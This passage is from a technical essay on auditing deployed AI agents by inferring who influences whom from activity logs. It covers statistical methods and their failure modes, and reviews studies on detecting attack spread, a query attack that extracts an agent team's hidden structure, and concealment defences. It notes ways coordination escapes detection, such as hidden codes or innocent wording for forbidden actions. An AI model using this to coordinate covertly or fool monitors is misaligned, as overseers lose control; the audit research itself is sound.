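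Honorio and Ortiz fitted their games to Senate votes from 1989 to 2010. Estimated influence was stronger within parties than between them, and it declined between parties over the period. In the last sessions, Barack Obama's estimated influence on Republicans rose and John McCain's fell. Honorio and Ortiz state that they are "definitely not implying" that they can identify the true graph of direct influences, and that validating it would take controlled experiments. Instructions from party leaders could produce similar patterns without any senator influencing another.

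If the log also contains payoffs, an analyst can recover the arrows in some games. *Provable Sample Complexity Guarantees for Learning of Continuous-Action Graphical Games* (Barik and Honorio, 2020) assumes that the analyst sees every agent's choices and a noisy measurement of its payoff. Its method recovers the exact graph from on the order of d³ log N samples, but again requires an incoherence condition. Agents that receive a numerical score for each task might provide such data, if the score reflects what they are pursuing.

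To test a fitted game, an auditor can set aside a third of the votes and check whether the model's stable outcomes occur in them about as often as it predicts. A good result supports the set of outcomes but not the arrows, because every graph with the same stable outcomes would get the same score.

### Influence on what an agent writes

As in the office email simulation, agents on a timetable can influence each other without affecting when they act. Suppose B posts every 20 minutes whatever happens, and A's messages determine whether B posts a test result or a password. A timing model will correctly estimate that A has no effect on when B posts, but an auditor may misread this as no influence at all.

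The usual remedy is to give each event a type, such as "reports a result" or "shares a credential", and estimate influence between types. With 40 agents and five types, there are 25 possible arrows for each ordered pair of agents, or 39,000 in total rather than 1,560. This adds little to the required log length, which depends on the logarithm of the number of possible sources for each target, and that rises only from 3.7 to 5.3. Rare event types are a bigger problem. If only one in twenty of B's posts shares a credential, collecting the same number of relevant events takes about twenty times as many posts. The labels can also be wrong, particularly if agents use innocent words for a forbidden action.

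For agents on a timetable, it may be better to treat each wake-up as a round and model what the agent chose to do, given what others had written since it last woke. An agent that wakes every 20 minutes makes 72 choices a day. This approach requires a record of every wake-up, including those that led to nothing. In the software that *Agents of Chaos* describes, an agent that finds nothing needing attention gives a standard reply, and the software suppresses it. An auditor with only a log of delivered messages therefore could not tell an agent that woke and chose to stay silent from one that never woke.

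Text features represent each message's meaning as a set of numbers, so they don't need a fixed list of message types. With 100 numbers per message, a linear model of how A's text affects B's has 10,000 coefficients for a single arrow. Using a single similarity score between the two texts reduces this to one coefficient, but it would miss A's influence when A tells B to delete a file and B replies "done".

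A permutation test can check for an association in content while keeping the timing fixed. The auditor measures how well A's messages predict what B writes next, then repeats the measurement 999 times, each time shuffling the contents of A's messages among their original times. If the real log gives a better prediction than all 999 shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The shuffling should stay within short periods and similar tasks, because otherwise two agents that move between topics together will appear linked.

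Agents A and B can show no association in a log because the chosen features miss a hidden code. If they do show an association, they may simply have read the same document.

### Agents that stop other agents

Transmission rates cannot be negative, so an agent that stops others from acting can distort the fitted graph. Suppose A prompts D at a rate of 1 per minute, but in half of the episodes C claims the task immediately and D does nothing for the whole ten-minute observation period. Across all episodes, D acts about once for every 11 minutes of waiting after A. The fitted rate from A is therefore about 0.09 per minute, less than a tenth of the true rate when C is absent. The fitted rate from C is zero, the same as for an agent that D never noticed.

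*Inference of multivariate exponential Hawkes processes with inhibition* (2022) fits a Hawkes model with negative influences and uses time-rescaling residuals to set how strong an estimated influence must be to count as an arrow. This is a sensible way to choose the threshold, but it makes passing the same test on the same data weaker evidence that the model fits.

Inhibition is hard to detect in agents that rarely act. Suppose D normally acts once every ten minutes, and a message from C might silence it for five. Without inhibition, we would expect an average of half an action in the five minutes after each message. If D's actions are random and independent, the probability of seeing none in six such windows would then be about 5 per cent. For an agent that normally acts once a day, it would take 864 empty windows to reach the same probability.

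An auditor can run this test by comparing D's activity after C's messages with its activity at similar stages of similar tasks. If D's activity is no lower after the messages, C could still be preventing one rare kind of action. If it is lower, C might only be announcing that the work is finished, and D would have stopped anyway.

### Clocks that are too coarse

Rounding log times to the minute has the same drawback as using one-minute bins. The fit cannot attribute D's action to a message from the same minute, so it has to attribute it to an agent that acted in an earlier minute. With the median delay in Eziz's data, 4.55 seconds, the message and the reply fall in the same minute 92 per cent of the time. Rounding also makes events appear simultaneous, which violates an assumption of the test by Baars and colleagues.

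To find out which arrows depend on the rounding, an auditor can replace each rounded timestamp with a random time within that minute, refit the model, and repeat this 100 times. An arrow that appears in nearly every fit does not depend on the order of events within a minute. If an arrow points from A to B in some fits and from B to A in others, the log does not show which agent acted first.

Arrows that pass this test can still be wrong if the agents' clocks are out of sync. If A's clock is two minutes slow, A's messages appear two minutes too early in all 100 versions. Where the log links messages to replies, a reply timestamped before the message it answers shows that the clocks are out of sync.

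### Graphs that change during the log

An operator may change an agent's model, prompt or contacts halfway through a log, but the fit estimates a single graph for the whole log. Suppose A prompts D at a rate of 1 per minute until an update, after which D ignores A. If half of the ten-minute episodes come after the update, the fitted rate is about 0.09, the same as when C silenced D in half of the episodes. This rate is wrong for both periods, and an auditor can't tell from it whether D was updated or C was silencing D.

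Fitting each period separately gives rates of about 1 and 0, but each fit uses less data. Honorio and Ortiz fitted a separate game to the Senate's votes in each Congress. Their sessions had between 215 and 613 votes, from which to estimate how much each of the 100 senators influenced each of the others.

Two graphs fitted to different data will differ somewhat by chance. To see how much, the auditor should also repeatedly divide the episodes at random into groups of the same sizes as the periods, fit a graph to each group, and compare the graphs. If the graphs for the real periods differ more than those from nearly all the random divisions, something has probably changed, though it may be the mix of tasks rather than which agents influence which.

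Dividing the log at the dates of known updates is better than trying many dates and keeping the one that shows the largest difference, which will exaggerate the change. Even if the periods look alike, the graph may have changed within each of them. For example, an agent that follows one coordinator during the day and another at night would produce the same average graph every week.

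## Tests on systems whose true connections are known

A model can pass every check on its own log and still have the wrong arrows, so measuring how often an estimator is right requires a system whose connections are already known. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test of the l1 estimator on real logs of deployed AI agents. The tests below use other estimators or other kinds of system, so they are indirect evidence about how the l1 estimator would perform in an audit.

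### What comes closest to a direct test

Suitable data may already exist. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), 16 agents search for the best spot on a map, and a fixed graph links each agent to three others. The experimenters used eight graphs and played 60 games of 15 rounds on each graph with each type of agent. For 16 agents with three parents each, d³ log N is about 75, so 60 games fall short of the main theorem's requirement even before its very large constants are included. A trial could still be worthwhile, since some of the 2014 simulations used fewer episodes than that. The study compares how well groups search and does not try to recover the graphs from the agents' moves. Recovering them would also require allowing for the map, because two agents may move to the same spot only because it is a good one.

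Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, fitted models of influence to agents on known graphs. Each agent started with an assigned opinion on a contested topic and wrote posts after seeing a random sample of posts from the agents linked to it. Software converted each post into a number between −1 and 1. The researchers supplied the existing links to the fitting procedure, so it could estimate their strengths but could not add a false link or miss a real one.

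The main finding was that the agents drifted towards an opinion that depended on the topic and the underlying language model, whatever their neighbours wrote. Someone who does not know the links could mistake this shared drift for influence between agents. Adding the drift to the model used to predict the group's average opinion reduced its error by up to 88 per cent.

A model that leaves out the pull can show influence where there is none. Suppose A starts at 0.5 and B at 0, neither reads the other, and in each round both move a quarter of the way towards 0.8. After one round, B is at 0.2. A model in which agents only average their own opinion with other agents' would fit this by giving A 40 per cent of the weight in B's new opinion, although the true weight is zero.

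*MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset from Moltbook, covers real deployed agents, but their true connections are not independently known. In one forum, for each of three accounts, 97.32 per cent of comments were followed by another agent's comment on the same post. The average wait for the first one ranged from 26 to 146 minutes. *MoltGraph* treats this as evidence that comments trigger other agents' behaviour. However, a busy thread would probably have received another comment anyway, and the identical percentages suggest that the three accounts were commenting on the same posts. The percentage should be compared with how often similar posts receive further comments when these accounts do not comment.

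*CausalPlan* (2025) is the method in this group most similar to the l1 fit. It uses regression to find which earlier actions and circumstances each agent's action depends on, but it penalises the squares of the coefficients, so the analyst needs a threshold or a statistical test to decide which influences are real. The argument that this recovers the true graph depends on faithfulness, meaning that the dependences in the data match the graph's arrows exactly, with none cancelling out. Only a comparison with a known graph could show whether real agents meet this condition.

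### Inferring links from what agents write

Several tests compare inferred links with known ones, but they use the content of the agents' messages. In *CIA*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) investigated whether an outsider could discover the design of a commercial agent team just by using it. The outsider can send the team a question and read its final answer, but cannot see the messages between agents.

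The attack first sends a query that makes each agent pass on the reasoning of the agents before it, so that the final answer contains the whole team's reasoning. It then measures how similar the agents' texts are. If two texts are similar enough, the attack infers a link between their agents, directed from the one that finished first to the other.

Wu and colleagues tested this on teams built by three automatic design tools for four sets of 100 tasks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. Across the twelve combinations of tool and task set, the average team size ranged from 3 to 7 agents and the average number of links from 3 to 12. A link in the true graph means that one agent was designed to receive the other's output.

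Their headline measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one true link and one absent link at random. The AUC is the probability that the method gives the true link the higher score, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The attack averaged 0.87 and peaked at 0.99. GPT-5, given the recovered texts and asked to score every pair, managed between 0.44 and 0.70. (For one setting the main results give 0.81 and later tables 0.748, but the lower figure would only reduce the average to 0.86.)

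The peak is less impressive because it comes from teams in which nearly every possible link was present. These teams averaged 3.07 agents and 3.14 links, and since messages only go forward, three agents can have at most three links. Most of the other graphs were also dense. The five-agent teams had more than eight of their ten possible forward links, and only one of the twelve settings had fewer than half of its possible links.

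In graphs this dense, the order in which agents finish reveals much about the links. A rule that uses no text could draw an arrow from each agent to every agent that finishes later. Wu and colleagues say their measure covers "all possible edges". If that includes both directions of every pair, then judging from the average numbers of agents and links, this rule's AUC would be about 0.92 across the twelve settings, higher than the attack's, and about 0.99 in the setting with the peak. If they scored only forward pairs, the rule would be no better than guessing, but the smallest teams would have had hardly any absent links to test. A comparison with this rule would have shown how much the text contributed.

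An auditor can learn more from a test that removed one component of the attack. Agents that share a language model and a task write similar things even if they never communicate, so the full attack learns to separate what all the texts have in common from what is particular to each, and compares only the second part. Without this step, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.63, little better than guessing. Including the step also cut the share of absent links wrongly reported as present by at least half in every setting. The step resembles the sparse plus low-rank models for hidden causes and works for the same reason, since a shared model and task affect every agent in the team.

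The attack also strengthens the connections it measures, because its query includes an instruction for each agent to review its predecessors' reasoning and use it. The teams' accuracy hardly changed, but the experiment still cannot show how much each agent would have relied on the others without this instruction.

The designed graph also differs somewhat from the influence graph. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that looks for a smaller set of links within a team's design. The smaller set reduced communication overhead while maintaining task performance, so some designed links seem to make little difference to the result. An inference method that left out those links would score lower on a test like Wu and colleagues', even though it might describe influence more accurately.

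### The same accuracy in a larger system

Among 1,200 agents, most of the arrows reported by a method with an AUC of 0.87 could be false. Suppose a method gives only yes-or-no answers, finds 80 per cent of the true arrows and wrongly reports 5 per cent of the absent ones. Its AUC is 0.875. In a five-agent team with 8 arrows among 20 ordered pairs, it would report about six true arrows and, on average, fewer than one false one. Among 1,200 agents with five parents each, it would report 4,800 true arrows and about 71,600 false ones, so about 15 in every 16 reported arrows would be false.

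F1 is more informative here because false links lower it. Wu and colleagues report values between 0.66 and 0.86. In *Illusion*, Cheung, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained more than 0.87 with the same attack on teams arranged as chains, trees and stars. They label this the attack's "oracle" performance, so it is best read as an upper limit. GPT-5.4 scored just over 0.62 simply by reading the messages.

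They were mainly interested in a defence that operators could use to keep a team's structure confidential. The defence reduced F1 to 0.62 for the attack and to below 0.38 for GPT-5.4. The inferences are therefore less reliable when someone is trying to prevent them, and an auditor looking for unsanctioned coordination cannot rule that out.

Cheung and colleagues assume that the observer already has the messages between agents, in order, which is closer to an auditor's position than having to extract them with a query. Their graphs are also sparser, because a chain, tree or star has one fewer link than it has agents. For timing data, the incoherence condition fails completely when a chain always starts with the same agent. Text can help there, because the third agent may repeat something that only the second agent wrote, but an action log without text lacks this evidence.

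### Scoring influence in execution traces

Venkatesh and colleagues come closer to ordinary monitoring, since their system, CASPIAN, follows the agents' activity without sending them anything. It scores the influence of one agent on another by transfer entropy:

influence of i on j = I(i's activity now ; j's behaviour now | j's earlier behaviour),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. CASPIAN first estimates how much of j's behaviour its own past would predict. It then measures how strongly the remainder depends on what i did. It does this separately for messages, shared memory, tools and execution data such as response times and errors.

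This calculation includes the source and the target but no third agent. If an orchestrator sends similar instructions to two workers, one worker's output may help predict the other's, even after allowing for the other's own past. The l1 fit includes all the candidates together, so it can in principle attribute both workers' behaviour to the orchestrator. CASPIAN instead is given a graph of possible links at the start and uses it to exclude pairs with no channel between them.

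The test used 727 scenarios, 169 of them harmless, from two collections of attacks on agent teams. Venkatesh and colleagues ran each scenario in four software frameworks, giving 2,908 traces. CASPIAN's first task was to distinguish traces in which an attack was spreading from harmless ones. Its AUC was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the framework and type of attack. In AutoGen, its overall AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the best existing detector and 0.81 for a language model given the whole trace.

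The comparison is less clear for a framework in which agents debate, where the overall AUC is 0.915 in one table and 0.875 in another. The AUC for each type of attack is between 0.858 and 0.894. An overall figure should not be higher than all of its parts, so 0.915 is probably a mistake. Even the lowest value, 0.858, is higher than the best competing detector's 0.80.

These figures all score whole traces, and CASPIAN could raise a correct alarm even if its graph was wrong. The second task tests the arrows more directly, because CASPIAN had to name the agents that acted as origin, amplifier and bridge in attacks that succeeded.

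| What CASPIAN had to identify | Correct, worst to best setting |
|---|---|
| Origin | 73–86% |
| Amplifier | 69–81% |
| Bridge | 65–73% |
| All three at once | 33–51% |

These percentages are hard to judge because the paper does not give the size of the teams. If there were five agents, independent random guesses would get all three roles right less than 1 per cent of the time, so CASPIAN plainly does better than chance. But an auditor who used it to write a full account of an attack would have at least one role wrong in about half the cases or more. The origin is the easiest role to identify, but it was also the agent where the benchmark had planted malicious content. A coordinator that gives ordinary-looking instructions would probably stand out less.

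Venkatesh and colleagues also tested CASPIAN with less data. With messages alone, its AUC for detecting attacks fell from 0.906 to 0.806, and at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent on harmless traces it caught 61 per cent of attacks instead of 79. Leaving out only the execution data lowered the AUC to 0.883, so these data add a little to the other three channels. Execution data are the closest of the four channels to a bare action log, but there is no result for them alone, so the experiment does not show whether they would be enough.

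### When agents behave alike without any connection

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, built a system designed to mislead anyone who observes only behaviour. They divided 12 small neural networks into three groups of four and gave each group a fixed rule for choosing among four actions. Each network learned its group's rule separately. The networks never exchanged messages, and no network's reward depended on what another did.

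Given the same input, members of a group chose the same action 98.4 per cent of the time. Two standard clustering methods applied to this agreement recovered the three groups perfectly. The agents were not coordinating, but an auditor could easily have reported the groups as three coordinating teams.

Berg and colleagues instead examined the networks' internal states (the activity of their artificial neurons). They calculated the mutual information between each pair of agents' states, used these values as edge weights in a graph, and looked for the division that cut the least total weight. The method found no meaningful boundary in this system, as average mutual information within the proposed groups was only 1.01 times that between them.

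The experimenters obtained this correct result by giving every agent a different random input during the measurements. When all the agents received the same input, the three false groups reappeared in both the internal states and the behaviour. Examining internal states was therefore not enough without also controlling the inputs. Someone working from an existing log cannot control the inputs, and deployed agents often read the same documents.

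In another experiment, the 12 agents did have coordinated rewards, earning more when their group chose the same action and a bonus when two designated partners matched. The method separated one group cleanly from the other two in four of five runs, and identified all six pairs of partners in every run. When two agents swapped groups during training, average reward dipped briefly, then returned to its old level, but the internal states showed the new grouping in all five runs.

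The groups that Berg and colleagues found are best described as agents that respond to the same signal, so these results do not show that the method can detect influence in the interventional sense. Members of a group received the same target as an input, which is enough to make their internal states statistically dependent. The agents received nothing from each other within an episode, so changing one agent's action would not have changed what its partner did in that episode. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information cannot separate direct influence from common input.

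Their experiment with a language model is further from an audit, because it had no separate agents to influence each other and the results concern how one model represents a story. They gave a model with about 600 million parameters short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and treated its internal states at the four names as four agents. The method recovered the teams described in the text in all five runs. When the text put Alice in a team with Bob but described her working closely with Carol, the method still recovered the stated teams every time.

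### Neurons

Neuroscientists have worked on this inference problem for much longer, using recordings of which neurons fired and when. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020), Das and Fiete simulated networks of neurons whose wiring they knew and tried to recover that wiring from the activity. Even sophisticated methods, given unlimited data from every neuron in the circuit, tended to infer connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected.

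These errors arose because the model used for inference differed from the process that generated the activity, which is unavoidable with real data. No hidden neuron was involved. When two neurons fire together because of their connections to others, a method with the right model can work that out. If the model is slightly wrong, it leaves some of the correlation unexplained, and the method infers a false connection to account for it. The agents with fixed delays were a simple example.

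The problem was worst in networks with strong connections, where activity is highly correlated. Agents that reliably answer each other may well form such a network. Das and Fiete suggest that recording a circuit while an outside input suppresses its activity might reduce the bias, but this would require intervening in the system.

### Microservices

A microservice system splits an application, such as an online shop, into many small programs that call each other over a network. It resembles an agent deployment in some ways, and engineers can usually find out which service depends on which. They also have a practical reason to infer influence, because a fault in one service can slow down many others. A slow database delays the service that called it, so influence can run in the opposite direction to the call.

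In 2024, Pham, Ha and Zhang compared nine causal discovery methods and 21 methods for finding the source of a failure. No method did best in all situations, and methods that did well on synthetic data did not reliably do well on real systems. *RCAEval*, a later benchmark from the same group, contains 735 failures from three microservice systems. It mainly tests whether a method can find the faulty component, and a method could do that even if several arrows elsewhere in its graph were wrong.

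In a more recent test of the same kind, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) applied four causal discovery methods, including Granger causality and FCI, which allows for hidden causes, to records from an online market. A method succeeded if its top three candidates included the true source of the fault. All four did worse than a simple control that picked whichever measurements looked most abnormal.

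The control found the source in 64.3 per cent of cases when it was given the kind of component to search, and in 14.3 per cent, close to chance, when it was not. The choice of candidates mattered more than the algorithm. An auditor makes the same choice when deciding which agents and events to include, and a sophisticated fit may not make up for a poor choice. However, none of the four methods was an l1-penalised cascade model, and the test scored the ranking of candidates without checking individual inferred connections.

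### Which tests resemble an audit

The table compares these tests on the points that matter most for a bare action log.

| Test | Graph | Evidence used | Observation | Shared or hidden causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3–7 agents on average, mostly dense | text and order | active, through a special query | same task and often the same model |
| Cheung and colleagues | chains, trees and stars, all sparse | text and order | messages already in hand | same task and model |
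| Venkatesh and colleagues | size not given, possible links known | messages, memory, tools and execution data | passive | shared tasks and prompts |
| Berg and colleagues | 12 agents in three groups | internal states | active, with chosen inputs | shared inputs, varied on purpose |
| Das and Fiete | strongly connected simulated neurons | activity over time | passive | none, every neuron recorded |
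| *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* | services in an online market | measurements over time | passive | likely, as in any real system |

CASPIAN's test most resembles an audit with full logs, because it used passive records from several real agent frameworks. Its results are useful to an auditor who can read messages and tool outputs and already knows which agents could affect which. The test by Cheung and colleagues is relevant to an auditor who has a transcript but no record of who received each message. Neither test provides much evidence about logs that contain only names and times.

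For such a log, the closest evidence comes from outside AI. The microservice tests used passive measurements of real software, where some causes go unrecorded, and their results are discouraging. Das and Fiete's simulations are more artificial, but the methods made systematic errors even with better data than any auditor will have. The l1 method's own simulations used larger and sparser networks than the agent tests, but had no hidden causes and no mismatch between the model and the data.

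The higher scores among agents came from richer evidence, such as text, internal states or a list of possible links. Wu and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.87, but they did not test a timing method and their teams were very small, so this figure does not show how accurate a timing method is likely to be.

A partial test on a large system may already be possible. Investigators matched posts on the OpenAI message board to the agents that wrote and read them. Someone with access to those data could keep only the names and times, run the l1 fit, and count the arrows between agents that had never received anything from each other, directly or through files. Where the record of reads is complete, every such arrow is a false report of direct influence. The remaining arrows would still need checking, because an agent may have ignored a post it read.

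## From an estimated graph to an audit finding

An auditor who has fitted a graph needs to know how likely each reported arrow is to be real. The recovery theorem of Daneshmand and colleagues gives a different probability. With n episodes and a penalty λ, the fit finds all of D's parents and no other agents with probability at least

1 − 2e^(−Kλ²n).

The probability in the theorem is how often the whole procedure would succeed if it were repeated on many logs from the same system. The bound includes an unknown constant, K, and holds only if the system meets the incoherence condition and the others, which an auditor cannot verify without knowing the true graph. Success means getting every arrow right, and when the fit fails, the theorem does not limit how many arrows are wrong. An auditor therefore cannot convert the bound into a probability for the arrow from A to D. Daneshmand and colleagues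 leave confidence intervals for individual arrows to future work, along with missing observations and actions that have causes outside the network.

### Why most reported arrows may be false

The earlier example of 1,200 agents assumed a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, but most reported arrows can be false even at 1 per cent. If 1,000 agents have three parents each, there are 3,000 true arrows among 999,000 ordered pairs. A method that finds 90 per cent of the true arrows and wrongly reports 1 per cent of the absent ones will report 2,700 true arrows and 9,960 false ones, so only about 21 per cent of the arrows it reports are true.

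For 90 per cent of the reported arrows to be real, the method could report only 300 false ones, a false-positive rate of 0.03 per cent. The method in *Causal Link Discovery with Unequal Edge Error Tolerance* (2025) lets the user choose this rate, which then holds for any amount of data, but the proof assumes that relationships are linear. If a complete record of reads ruled out nine in ten of the absent pairs in advance, and the error rates stayed the same for the rest, the share of real arrows would rise to 73 per cent.

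False arrows also distort the search for a coordinator. With 1,000 agents and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, an agent that influences nobody will have about ten outgoing arrows. If the errors are independent, one or two of the 1,000 agents will have more than 20 false outgoing arrows by chance.

### Refitting the graph on half the log

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, propose keeping only the arrows that keep reappearing when the data change:

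1. Draw half of the episodes at random.
2. Fit the graph to that half and note which arrows have rates above zero.
3. Repeat this about 100 times with new random halves.
4. Keep the arrows that appear in at least a share π of the fits, such as 90 per cent.

The expected number of false arrows among those kept is at most

q² / ((2π − 1) × m),

where q is the average number of arrows in a half-log fit and m is the number of possible arrows. Suppose that, for the 1,000 agents, each half-log fit returns 12,660 arrows. With π = 0.9, the bound is about 200 false arrows, compared with 9,960 in the single fit. The reduction is so large because an arrow that appears by chance in one half of the log is unlikely to appear in 90 of 100 halves. Many weak true arrows will also fail to reappear, because half a log contains less evidence.

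Unlike the recovery theorem, this bound has no unknown constants and holds for a log of any length. It assumes that the episodes are independent, so if agents share memory, the auditor should draw whole batches of episodes. It also assumes that the fit does no worse than guessing and that the false arrows are exchangeable (roughly, that all are equally likely to appear).

Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may not be exchangeable, but the bound held up well in their tests. They illustrate the method on 115 measurements of vitamin production in a bacterium, with the activity of 4,088 genes as candidate explanations. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so selecting any shuffled gene would be an error. An ordinary l1 fit, with the penalty chosen for best prediction, selected 14 shuffled genes. Stability selection ranked four of the six unshuffled genes ahead of every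 shuffled one.

Exchangeability describes many agent logs poorly. The monitor that responds quickly to two planners acts before 90 per cent of D's actions in almost any half of the log, as it does in the whole log, so its false arrow appears in nearly every fit. Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011) removes the exchangeability assumption, but its bound limits only the number of arrows that survive the procedure even though the fit rarely selects them. The bound does not cover the monitor's false arrow, because the fit selects it often.

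Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso is more likely to remove the monitor. It repeats the fit many times, penalising each candidate by a new random amount each time. Suppose each penalty is either λ or 2λ, with equal probability. With unlimited data, the fit leaves out the monitor only when the monitor's penalty is 2λ and both planners' penalties are λ, which happens one time in eight. The monitor therefore appears in 87.5 per cent of fits and each planner in all of them. Keeping only the candidates that appear in at least 90 per cent of fits gives the correct graph, but a threshold of 80 per cent would also keep the monitor.

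For linear regression, Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the randomised lasso can select the right variables even when the incoherence condition fails, provided the correlations among candidate variables meet a weaker condition. It may still miss small effects. The proof shows that a suitable threshold exists, but an auditor cannot calculate it from the log.

### Confidence intervals for a single arrow

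The l1 penalty makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, because it shrinks the estimates and sets many of them to exactly zero. Resampling the data does not reliably solve this problem either. van de Geer, Bühlmann and colleagues (2013), in *On asymptotically optimal confidence regions and tests for high-dimensional models*, remove the effect of the shrinkage from one estimate at a time. For candidate j in a linear regression, the steps are:

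1. Fit the outcome Y with the l1 penalty, using the table X of all the candidates' activity. Call the estimates β.
2. Run a second l1 fit that predicts candidate j's activity from the other candidates' activity. Call what it leaves unexplained r.
3. Correct the estimate: b_j = β_j + r·(Y − Xβ) / (r·X_j).
4. Report the 95 per cent interval b_j ± 1.96 × σ × |r| / |r·X_j|, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

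The correction uses only the part of j's activity that the other candidates' activity does not predict. If j nearly always acts together with another agent, r is small and the interval is wide. A wide interval is more informative than a bare l1 estimate, which might assign the whole influence to one of the two agents with no measure of uncertainty.

The interval does not require the incoherence condition or a minimum strength for the true influences, but the number of parents must be small compared with √n / log p. With 1,000 candidates, this ratio is 4.6 for 1,000 observations and 14.5 for 10,000. The guarantee becomes exact only as the data grow. van de Geer and colleagues extend the method to generalised linear models, which include logistic models of agents that act in rounds.

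*Statistical Inference for Networks of High-Dimensional Point Processes* (Wang, Kolar and Shojaie, 2020) adapts these steps for agents that act repeatedly, using the Hawkes process. The method also allows for event counts being noisier when an agent is busier. The test for an arrow from j to i measures how closely the unpredictable part of j's activity matches the part of i's activity that the other agents do not explain. If there is no arrow, the square of the standardised result should exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

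The theory assumes constant background rates, linear effects and a known form of decay. It also requires s² × ρ² × log p to be small compared with T^(1/5), where p is the number of agents, T the number of time steps, ρ the largest number of parents, and s the largest number of agents needed to predict another agent's activity. With 1,000 agents and s = ρ = 3, T must far exceed 50 trillion. Simulations suggest the method works with much less data. With 50 processes, the rate of false arrows came under control as T rose to 2,000.

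Wang, Kolar and Shojaie also applied the test to recordings of 25 neurons. To check whether they had enough data, they shuffled each neuron's activity over time, which destroyed any real connections. After shuffling, 0.32 per cent of possible arrows were significant, which they take as a sign that the conditions probably hold. But a well-calibrated test would have given about 5 per cent, so the test seems to have been too conservative on the shuffled data. Shuffling also removes the effects of hidden common causes, so the check cannot detect them.

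Even valid intervals produce many false arrows if an auditor examines every pair separately. In the example, 5 per cent of the intervals for the 996,000 absent arrows, or 49,800, would exclude zero by chance.

### Limiting the share of false arrows

The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported arrows that are false. In an example from *Network inference* (2009), the limit on this rate is 5 per cent and the method reports 100 connections, so about five of them should be false. *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* prefers this measure to the chance of making even one error, because the goal is to find "promising avenues of investigation", and a few wrong leads do little harm.

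The standard Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts from a p-value for each arrow, which is the probability of evidence at least this strong if the arrow is absent. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05 / m, and reports the first k arrows. If the auditor reports 2,000 arrows among the 999,000 pairs, each has a p-value of at most 0.0001.

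Javanmard and Javadi (2018), in *False Discovery Rate Control via Debiased Lasso*, point out that p-values from corrected l1 estimates are correlated, so the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee may fail. A version that allows any correlation would make the limit about 14 times stricter for 999,000 pairs and miss many true arrows. They propose a less severe procedure for linear regression, which also counts an arrow as false if its sign is wrong, for example if A restrains D but is reported as prompting it. However, the number of parents must be small compared with √n / (log p)², which is only about 2 for n = 10,000 observations and p = 1,000 candidates.

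Knockoffs don't require p-values. The analyst creates an artificial copy of each candidate that has the same relationships with the other candidates but no effect on the outcome, then keeps the real candidates that clearly outperform their copies. In linear regression, this works for a log of any length with at least twice as many observations as candidates, whatever the pattern among the candidates. Otherwise, the analyst must know the joint distribution of the candidates' activity, which an auditor of someone else's agents seldom does.

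The method in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for mistakes about direction, and marks a direction as ambiguous when the data do not determine it. The expected share of false links is at most (Δ + 1) × α, plus the chance that a preliminary step misses a link it should keep. Here Δ is the largest number of links any agent has, and α is a significance level the user chooses. If no agent has more than six links, α = 0.01 gives a limit of 7 per cent before adding the chance of a missed link. With an orchestrator linked to 40 agents, the limit becomes 41 per cent. The proof assumes linear relationships, no feedback loops and no hidden common causes, so it would not cover agents that reply to each other.

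### Why these tools miss hidden causes

Confidence intervals, stability selection and false discovery rate control account for how much an estimate would vary from one log to another. A hidden common cause shifts the estimate in the same direction in every log. If an unlogged scheduler causes a false arrow between two of its workers, the confidence interval for that arrow narrows around the wrong rate as the log grows. The arrow also appears in every half of a long log, and its p-value is practically zero, so it passes stability selection and any limit on the false discovery rate.

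Wang and Shojaie simulated a network of 200 processes, half of them hidden, with 200 true arrows among the recorded processes. An l1 fit that ignored the hidden processes had to report about 400 false arrows to find all the true ones. With the longer recording, their correction for hidden causes found nearly all the true arrows and about 50 false ones, so about one reported arrow in five was false even in conditions that suited the correction. Wang and Shojaie describe their method as a way to generate causal hypotheses.

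They also suggest a check that an auditor could copy. After fitting a graph to 25 neurons, they refitted it with 5, 10 and then 15 neurons removed, as if nobody had recorded them. Every arrow in the smaller graphs was also in the full one. If removing a few logged agents creates new arrows among the rest, agents missing from the log could easily have created false arrows too. If no new arrows appear, the result is less informative, because a scheduler that drives every agent would produce false arrows in both the full graph and the smaller ones.

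### Reporting an absent arrow

A rate of zero from A to D can mean that A does not influence D. It can also result from a weak influence, too few shared episodes, or masking, where the fit attributes A's influence to another agent that usually acts at the same time.

*Significant inference and confidence sets for graphical models* (Koldanov and Koldanov, 2025) divides pairs into those shown to have a link, those shown to have none, and those in a zone of uncertainty. Failing to find a link is not enough to put a pair in the second group. Ten uncertain pairs leave 2^10, or 1,024, graphs compatible with the data.

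It is almost impossible to show that one agent has no influence on another, because no log can be used to tell zero influence from an extremely weak one. One of Koldanov and Koldanov's procedures declares a link absent only when its p-value is extremely close to 1. With 999,000 pairs and an error allowance of 2.5 per cent, a truly absent arrow would meet the initial threshold in about one log in 40 million. Nearly every absent arrow would therefore remain in the zone of uncertainty.

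The solution is to ask whether an influence exceeds a chosen strength. *Causal and conditional tail coefficients* (Bücher and Krali, 2026) does this for a measure of how extreme values of one variable accompany large values of another. The paper calculates an interval for every pair, wide enough that all the intervals together should contain their true values with a chosen probability. A pair is classed as above the threshold if its whole interval is above it, below if the whole interval is below it, and undecided otherwise. An auditor could use the same three categories with a threshold such as "A prompts D in one episode in a hundred".

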